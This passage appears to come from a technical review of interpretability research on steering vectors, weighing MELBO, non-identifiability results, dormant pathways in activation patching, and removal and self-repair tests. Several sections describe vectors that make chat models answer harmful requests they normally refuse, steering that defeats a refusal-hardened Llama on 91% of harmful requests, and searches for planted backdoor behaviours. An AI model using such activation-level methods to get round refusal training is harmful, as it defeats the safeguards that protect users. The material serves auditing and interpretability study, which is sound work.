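A single linear readout can't easily explain this. Suppose the model writes code whenever its activation has a large enough component along one direction w. The squared cosines between w and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can have a typical cosine with w of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions has a typical cosine with w of about 0.022. The code vectors would then be at most about 1.6 times as well aligned with w as random ones, so many random vectors of similar length should produce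 code too. More likely, later layers can produce the same behaviour through several different readouts, or they respond to the vectors in a strongly nonlinear way.

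## Whether a large effect identifies a feature

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner base MELBO on the claim that a vector "must be important" if its effect on later activations is abnormally large for the vector's length. They argue that such an effect is evidence that later computation uses the vector, even if the vector means something only on unusual inputs.

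The principle would be useful if it held, because a search for large effects can start from one prompt, whereas an SAE needs a large sample of text and may leave out a feature that matters only on text unlike that sample. Mack and Turner offer the principle as an intuition for why MELBO works and don't test it extensively. They suggest testing whether the search works better on networks trained with more noise in their activations, as it should if noise stability is the reason it works.

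### From effect to feature

The argument has five steps:

1. Random vectors of a given length change later layers little.
2. This vector has the same length and changes them a great deal.
3. So later layers are unusually sensitive along it.
4. So it overlaps with something those layers read.
5. So it is a feature.

The first two steps are measurements that depend on the choice of random control. They imply, almost by definition, that the network is unusually sensitive to the learned direction, but only for the activations and perturbation lengths tested.

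The step from sensitivity to overlap is also sound. Apart from the rescaling in the Norm step, a vector perpendicular to everything that later layers read can't change anything. But the overlap can be spread across many directions. Suppose a vector in 4,096 dimensions has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 perpendicular readout directions. The squares of these overlaps add up to 1, compared with 0.024 for a typical random vector, yet the vector isn't close to any of the 100 directions.

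A large effect on the output does not show that a direction is a feature. A feature is a variable that the network computes and later uses, and sensitivity to a direction is no evidence that earlier layers compute anything along it. A direction can also overlap with a feature without being one. Mack and Turner first claim only that effective vectors "place significant weight on structurally important directions", but in a footnote they say that, if features are directions, each learned vector is clearly a specific feature.

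### What a search does to the evidence

MELBO adjusts a vector until its effect stops growing, so the result will beat random vectors even in a network that has learned nothing. A large square matrix of independent random numbers stretches one direction twice as much as it stretches a typical random vector. For a product of L such matrices, the ratio is about

√( (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L )

which is 4.8 for eight matrices. This calculation leaves out residual connections, which would probably lower the ratio, and nonlinear functions. It still shows that an effect several times larger than that of random noise can come from the search alone.

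A fairer comparison runs the same search on a control, such as the same architecture with untrained weights. Both searches should use the same number of starting points and optimisation steps, and the same vector length relative to the activations. If the search found a fivefold advantage over random vectors in the untrained network and a fiftyfold advantage in the trained one, only the tenfold difference between them would be evidence about training. The comparison has to measure effects on later activations, because an untrained model produces nonsense text with or without an added vector.

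Optimisation can also produce meaningful output that the network never learned. A commenter on the MELBO post pointed out that even a randomly initialised network will output a chosen fact if someone optimises its input vectors to produce it. MELBO is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't optimise for any particular output.

Mack and Turner expect longer vectors to produce more varied but less meaningful behaviour. To find the most important features, they recommend a small vector length R and more computation.

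### Mixtures of features

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular features and g is a direction that later layers ignore, each of length 1. Consider the vector

v = 0.6 f₁ + 0.6 f₂ + 0.53 g

It also has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28 = 1. If each feature starts to affect the text when its amount rises by 5, these are the lengths needed to bring out f₁ in a model with 4,096 dimensions:

| Direction | Cosine with f₁ | Length needed |
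|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 5 |
| v | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| Typical random direction | 0.016 | 320 |

Compared with a random vector, v looks almost as effective as the feature itself, and at the same length it also brings out f₂. But v is 53 degrees away from both f₁ and f₂. If f₁ stood for computer games and f₂ for building things, the steered model might write about Minecraft, and a reader could easily conclude that v was a Minecraft feature. The text alone wouldn't show whether the network has such a feature or only the two more general ones.

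Optimisation partly prevents the vector from including g, the part the network ignores. At a fixed length, any component along g leaves less for f₁ and f₂ without adding to the effect, so a search that reaches a true peak will end at a vector made only of f₁ and f₂.

Whether the search then separates f₁ from f₂ depends on the exponent p from the mixture test. With equal weights, the sum inside that formula is 1 for either pure feature and 2^(1 − p/2) for an even mixture. At p = 2 both are 1, so the search can stop anywhere between the two features. At p = 2.3 the sum for the mixture is 0.90, so the pure features have only a slight advantage. Because MELBO requires its vectors to be perpendicular, no later vector can equal either feature if the first is an even mixture of f₁ and f₂.

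### Vectors that behave alike

Contrastive vectors lack even this protection against ignored parts, because nobody optimises their effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour therefore can't determine which direction represents a concept. They call a steering vector identifiable if only its multiples give the same outputs as it does for every prompt and steering strength.

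Their proof uses a linear approximation. If J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output scores, adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. Let v₀ be any vector with Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Multiplying v₀ by different numbers gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that J is not zero. These assumptions don't guarantee that a suitable v₀ exists. A model has far more output scores than activation dimensions, so every activation direction could change the scores at least slightly. They cite evidence that J's *effective* rank is low, meaning that most of its singular values are small. But a direction with a small singular value still has a small effect, and the same v₀ would have to work for every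 prompt. The proposition therefore needs a further assumption, and in practice it probably holds only approximately.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate how many dimensions don't affect the output, but they use the variance of activations over 200 prompts rather than J. They find effective ranks of 57 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If they recorded one activation per prompt, the rank couldn't have exceeded 199 in any model. Low variance also doesn't imply low sensitivity, since the output may change sharply along a direction in which ordinary activations never vary. They acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between variance and sensitivity.

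Their experiments steer both models at the middle layer towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and use classifiers to score the text. They compare scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible. Adding random unit vectors perpendicular to v gave an average d of 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. This is largely what noise stability predicts, though how demanding the test is depends on the length of v. The model is steered with v both with and without the random vector, so the test doesn't show that an unrelated direction would work equally well.

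The contrastive vector and the first principal component of the same activations had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their steering scores differed little (d below 0.27). Scores can be similar because both vectors steer well or because neither does much, so this result is convincing only where both clearly move the score away from its unsteered level. In a test on different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifier scores, but noise widens the spread of scores, and d divides by that spread, so noise should lower d.

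The output scores don't support strict equivalence. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed them 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector did. Because the replacement also removes v, the ratio would be 0.71 even if any two vectors of that length had equal and unrelated effects. The paper also reports that the perpendicular vector changed the scores less than v did in "several Llama conditions", which implies that elsewhere it changed them at least as much. The outputs therefore differed even where the trait scores were similar.

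Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more behavioural data can't solve the problem, because a direction that has no effect on the output for any prompt can't be detected from outputs. They propose adding structural constraints: statistical independence between the recovered variables, sparsity, or a requirement that a direction work in the same way across different environments. They didn't test any of these. In their linear setting, a simpler constraint removes the ambiguity, which is to choose the shortest vector with a given effect. That vector is unique and has no component that leaves the output unchanged, but it could still be a mixture of features.

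### Eight hundred ways to write code

The perpendicular code vectors that Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found don't contain the original vector, so parts that the network ignores can't explain them. They searched for vectors at layer 8 that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 as the original. If each of the 800 vectors were a separate feature, code features alone would span 39% of the model's 2,048 dimensions.

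The new vectors aren't as effective as the original, though. Their length was about 20, while the original's was 7, and those that Goldman-Wetzler shortened to 7 had no effect on the test prompt. A principle based on effect relative to length would therefore favour the original.

A test with averages counts against a simple version of the proposal that all the vectors contain a little of one true code direction. If every vector has the same component along that direction, so does their average, which should then work equally well. But with the average of the first 20, the model still refused as it ordinarily does. That average has a length of only about 4.5, because perpendicular vectors partly cancel. When Goldman-Wetzler lengthened such averages to match the individual vectors, the averages produced code again. The length of the whole vector evidently matters, not just its component along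 one direction, so the response must be nonlinear.

Another commenter suggested that each vector stands for a different token common in code, and that the model continues from whichever token it is about to write. This explains how there could be hundreds of these vectors, but not why the lengthened averages work.

Goldman-Wetzler considered two other explanations. The model might represent a common concept in several redundant ways, so that it can use whichever interferes least with the other active features. Or the vectors might be adversarial perturbations with no counterpart in ordinary processing. At first there seemed to be many more vectors for code than for two rarer behaviours (posing as an alien species and setting science problems), which would have favoured redundancy over the adversarial explanation. But after reading more of the outputs, Goldman-Wetzler found about 800 vectors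 for the rarer behaviours too, which removes that evidence. The vectors also work on other prompts, but adversarial perturbations can do the same, so the question remains open.

### Dormant pathways

A direction can have a strong and specific effect even though no ordinary input uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for activation patching, which copies part of one run's activation into another. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter changes only the component along v:

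patched = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

Here a is the activation on the current input and a′ is the activation on another input. If the output changes as though a concept had changed, v may represent the concept, but the change alone does not establish this.

Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit, h₁, doesn't affect the output. The second unit, h₂, is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if something changed it. The output's value therefore comes entirely from h₃.

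Suppose x is 1 and the other input is 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored unit h₁ with the dormant unit h₂, also gives an output of 5. The activations differ along this direction because of h₁, and the patch spreads that difference over h₁ and h₂, giving (3, 2, 1). The patch thus uses the input information in h₁ to change h₂, which affects the output, although neither unit carries the signal to the output in an ordinary run.

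Steering can activate the dormant unit without the ignored part, because the experimenter chooses how far to push. A search for the unit vector that changes this network's output most would return (0, 2, 1)/√5, and 80% of its effect would pass through the dormant unit. This vector satisfies Mack and Turner's principle because later computation reads that unit, but the network doesn't use the unit on any input.

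Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before saying whom John hands a bottle of milk to, the model supplies "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They optimised two directions so that patching either one would make the model choose the repeated name instead. One was in the residual stream after layer 8, and the other was inside that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The MLP's output matrix discards at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP, so they also patched each direction without its discarded part.

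| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the log-odds between the two names. Patching the MLP direction had a considerable effect, but most of it disappeared without the ignored part. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. They expect directions like the MLP one to be common in MLPs and less common in the residual stream, where most steering happens.

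In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the optimisation method in question. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction can have an ignored part too. In the toy network, the h₃ direction really carries the signal but still fails the test. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

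That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, but it restores the full output of 5. The same happens for the direction that combines h₁ and h₂, because the output depends on only one direction and both shortened vectors lie along it. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's wider point. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

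Wu and colleagues also think that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since the model gets 91.6% of the answers right. They object that log-odds can fall by half without affecting behaviour, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true near even odds, but GPT-2 small usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7% still leaves about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a task, so three shifts of this size together would change the answer.

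The two groups largely agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. They also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues optimised each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may work only for that pair. The same concern applies to MELBO vectors trained on one prompt, although several of them also worked on other prompts.

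### What the successful searches support

MELBO supports the principle because it rewards no particular behaviour but still produces coherent ones. An arbitrary disturbance with a large effect would more plausibly cause repetition or nonsense. The planted behaviours are stronger evidence, because a vector that makes the network praise cheese must act on something the network learned during fine-tuning. The failure to find the planted multiplication error doesn't contradict the principle, since the principle doesn't imply that every feature has a large effect.

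Some vectors also have opposite effects when reversed. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, adding one vector made Qwen-14B-Chat answer a dangerous request it normally refuses. Subtracting ten times that vector made the model refuse to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoes. Mack takes this to suggest that the vector is an actual feature. A graded variable for refusal would behave this way, whereas there is no particular reason to expect it of a dormant trigger. But a vector that mixed the refusal variable with others would behave the same way, and another vector that overcame the refusal worked less well in reverse.

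Recovering a planted behaviour shows that a vector can set off a mechanism in the network, but not that the network itself uses that direction to set it off. For planted behaviours, an experimenter can check this by giving the model a problem that contains the trigger, such as 0+0, and measuring whether its activations move along the vector that produced the praise of cheese.

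## Whether an effective direction is used on ordinary inputs

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if pushing activations along it produces that behaviour. The model also uses the direction on ordinary inputs if activations differ along it when the model produces the behaviour unaided, and if later layers rely on that difference.

Steering tests whether later layers respond to a probe's direction, where a probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. It doesn't establish that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs, because the response could run through a pathway that is dormant on those inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes steering as "a causality test for probes", which can blur this distinction.

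### Activations that no prompt produces

A commenter under Mack and Turner's post objected that steering vectors may push activations to values that no input produces. The vectors would then show what someone can make the network do, not how it normally works. The commenter compared this to a computer program containing code that would run only if someone altered the program's state from outside. That code isn't needed to explain the program's output.

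Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a strong-sounding version of the objection. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves these points, and one would land exactly on another only by coincidence. The squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation is an analytic function of the model's weights (one that equals its Taylor series around every point), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The result covers contrastive vectors as well as random ones. Even if someone computes a vector to make two activations coincide, the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

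The theorem has limited bearing on whether ordinary inputs use a direction, because it concerns only exact matches. A random perturbation a billionth as long as the activation also produces an activation that no prompt produces, yet it almost never changes the output. The distance between steered and natural activations matters more, but Mishra and colleagues leave that analysis to future work.

They ran experiments on three small chat models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. They steered activations with a refusal vector or an "evil" persona vector, then searched position by position for tokens that would produce the same activations. The search recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed on steered ones at the first token. This is weak evidence, because the activation at the first position depends on a single token, and we wouldn't expect one token to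 have the same effect as a persona vector.

Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new harmful request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, but its activations were farther from the steered activations than with no examples. The prompt and the steering vector therefore probably overcome refusal in different ways, although a long prefix of harmless examples might also increase the distance.

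In another comparison, they forced the model's response to begin with "Here", which overcame most refusals in ordinary chat models. This never worked on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to withstand perturbations of its activations, but steering the same model succeeded on 91% of the harmful requests. Other prompts might still work, but the result shows that success with steering can be a poor guide to success with text.

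Other commenters on Mack and Turner's post doubted that staying close to normal activations matters so much, since attackers write prompts unlike ordinary text, and ordinary text seldom contains a backdoor's trigger. The original commenter agreed that restricting a search to normal activations doesn't work for finding backdoors. Mack and Turner also present their method as a way to learn how a model behaves on unusual inputs. For that purpose, sufficiency is valuable by itself, because an auditor would want to know that a model is capable of harmful behaviour.

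The range of typical activations is also hard to define. One reader proposed fitting a Gaussian to real activations and allowing only perturbations that stay in its high-density region. But points drawn from such a distribution lack the strong plateaus found around real activations, so this test would accept many points around which the network responds abnormally. Another reader suggested looking for a prompt that has the same effect as the vector. The original commenter thought this test would be weak because a search over tokens can produce many effects.

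### Natural variation along the direction

Testing whether the network uses a direction doesn't require defining those limits. If the network uses it, activations on ordinary prompts should vary along it, and this variation should predict what the network does.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 100 prompts that ask for something mildly inappropriate, such as a message with an unkind premise. For 42 of them, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. A probe trained on the activation at the last prompt token predicted whether the model would ask or answer, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 on held-out prompts (chance is 0.5).

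Much of this probably reflects the prompts. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a far smaller model that hadn't written any of the responses. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model represents that ambiguity. The smaller model's activations account for about 60% of the larger one's improvement over chance, and Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that the rest may partly come from the larger model representing the same prompts in more detail.

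Jalal-Kamali steered with the contrastive direction between prompts that led to a question and prompts that led to an answer, taken at layer 40 of 80. The direction also separated prompts not used to compute it. A randomly chosen prompt that led to a question lay farther along the direction than one that led to an answer 89% of the time in one half of the data and 96% in the other.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured separation in six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality traits, truthfulness and safety by dividing the squared length of the contrastive vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which is how quickly the model's preference for the target answer rises as steering gets stronger.

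Vector length could explain part of that correlation. If the vector is added at its natural length, a longer vector both raises the ratio and changes the activations more. But the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences it was computed from, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, predicted steerability almost as well.

Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known feature direction to find out what the ratio measures. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the contrastive vector recovered that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the vector is a poor estimate of the feature direction. The experiment can't show whether a network uses the direction, because no network processes the artificial activations. They also warn that separation in real models may be a geometric property with no role in the computation.

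### Removing the direction

A removal test starts from behaviour that the model already produces by itself. For a direction v of length 1, the experimenter replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v) v

so that later layers find nothing along v. If the network uses the direction, the behaviour should become rarer, while removing a random direction should leave it alone.

Jalal-Kamali first showed that adding the contrastive direction at every token position was enough to change how often the model asked a clarifying question. Without steering, the model asked one on 40% of the 50 test prompts. Adding the strongest steering vector, which was about as long as the activation itself, raised this to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. Adding a vector a quarter as long raised the rate from 40% to only 50%.

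For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali computed the direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers could otherwise add it back.

| Removed direction | Questions, first test (of 50) | Questions, second test (of 50) | Completions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 | – |
| Contrastive | 9 | 5 | 50 and 50 |
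| Random | 19 | 23 | 42 and 44 |

In the first test, removing the contrastive direction made the model stop asking a question on 14 prompts and start asking one on 2. In the second, it stopped on 18 and started on none. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one set of prompts. Removing the direction gives better evidence that the model uses it than steering alone does, though the direction might represent the prompt's ambiguity rather than a decision to ask about it.

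The random control is weaker than it looks in the table. The model has 8,192 dimensions, so an activation's component along an isotropic random direction is typically only about 1/90 of its length. Its component along the contrastive direction may be far larger, which would make removing that direction a much bigger change. Even a tiny change can reword a completion once it alters a single word, so the reworded completions that Jalal-Kamali cites as proof that the random removal did something don't show that the change was large. A stricter control would subtract as much from each activation along a random difference as it loses along the contrastive direction.

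Removal can also be a form of steering. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this point about neurons and similar components, and the arithmetic applies to any direction. They put every intervention on a scale where +1 is the ordinary value and −1 is the value on a matched prompt from the opposite class. Setting the value to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the two values and Δ is the opposite value minus the ordinary one. Suppose the component along the contrastive direction is 5 when the model asks a question and 3 when it answers. Then m is 4 and Δ is −2, so setting the component to 0 gives a dose of −4. This pushes the activation well past the value for answering, and the steering experiment had already shown that a push in that direction makes questions rarer. Setting the component to 4 instead would erase the difference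 between the classes without the extra push.

Removing a direction can activate a component that is normally inactive. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, with activation (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, removing the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which changes the output from x to 0. The direction therefore passes the removal test even though the network doesn't use it. A contrastive direction avoids this problem because h₂ is always 0 and so contributes nothing to a difference between means, but an optimised direction can still include h₂.

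### New prompts

A vector that works only on prompts similar to those used to find it may depend on their wording or format. This dependence is less likely if the vector also works on different prompts. Even then, there is only modest evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs, because adversarial perturbations can also transfer to new prompts.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. The effect of steering varied widely, even on new questions from the same dataset. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on nearly half of the questions, which an average over questions would hide.

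The answer format explained some of this variation. Steering worked better when the intended answer was one particular option, such as A rather than B or "Yes" rather than "No", and the favored option varied by dataset. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these formats in the training data. They conclude that a vector may not correspond to the intended concept at all.

They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer before the change generally stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, but steering had a weaker effect on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions, which is a drawback for steering a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

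In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute the vectors. Across 36 datasets, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the resulting vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai later found that closely related measures predict steerability in their six newer models. Braun suggests that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

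Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Testing whether a vector works on new prompts therefore can't identify which of these directions the model uses, if any. This is a practical example of the non-identifiability that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe.

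### Used directions with small effects

A network may use a direction even if removing it has little effect. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for the loss of an earlier part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and so would encourage the network to develop backups.

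Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models on general text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's direct effect.

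Some of the repair comes from the Norm step. A head's output often points the same way as the rest of the activation, so removing it makes the activation shorter, and Norm then scales up what remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15 and the scaling factor rises by 2%. The rest of Rushing and Nanda's formula is simple arithmetic:

change in score = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21

The measurement misses more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has responded to the head's removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and have less to erase when the head is removed. They doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

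Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the total effect on the answer. They then changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured the contribution E of components further on. Between doses of +1 and −1 it followed a nearly straight line:

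E = own + γλ

If a backup component switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise as the main signal was reduced. A sloped straight line means the component was already responding in the ordinary run. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. One such component in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the ordinary run and up to +3.9 as the main signal was reversed. In such cases, what looks like repair is the removal of opposition that was already present in the ordinary run.

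The evidence is narrower than the claim, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, and all four models did the same task. In that task, the Norm step explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate for general text. But the study shows how removal tests can mislead. Disabling a main neuron understates its importance, and a component that opposes the correct answer can look useless or harmful even though the network responds to it on every prompt.

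Removing components together can reveal some of what single removals miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance). Disabling the task's three main heads beforehand raised the AUC to 0.94.

These studies disabled heads, layers and neurons, but compensation could also weaken the effect of removing a direction. Compensation may be one reason Llama still asked questions on 9 and 5 prompts after Jalal-Kamali removed the contrastive direction. An imperfect estimate of the direction would have the same result.

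The average effect of removing a direction can also be small because the direction matters only in certain contexts. If removing it produces a KL divergence of 1 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the others, the average is 0.001. Rushing and Nanda found that heads have large direct effects on relatively few tokens, so they measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Removing the direction behind Mack's planted praise of cheese should have little effect on sums that don't contain the trigger.

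Finally, a perturbation may be too small to leave the plateau. The rounding unit in the theory of error correction outputs 1 for any input above 2/3. Reducing a feature from 1 to 0.7 would not change the unit's output, while reducing it to 0 would erase the feature. An experimenter who tried only the smaller reduction would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the feature.
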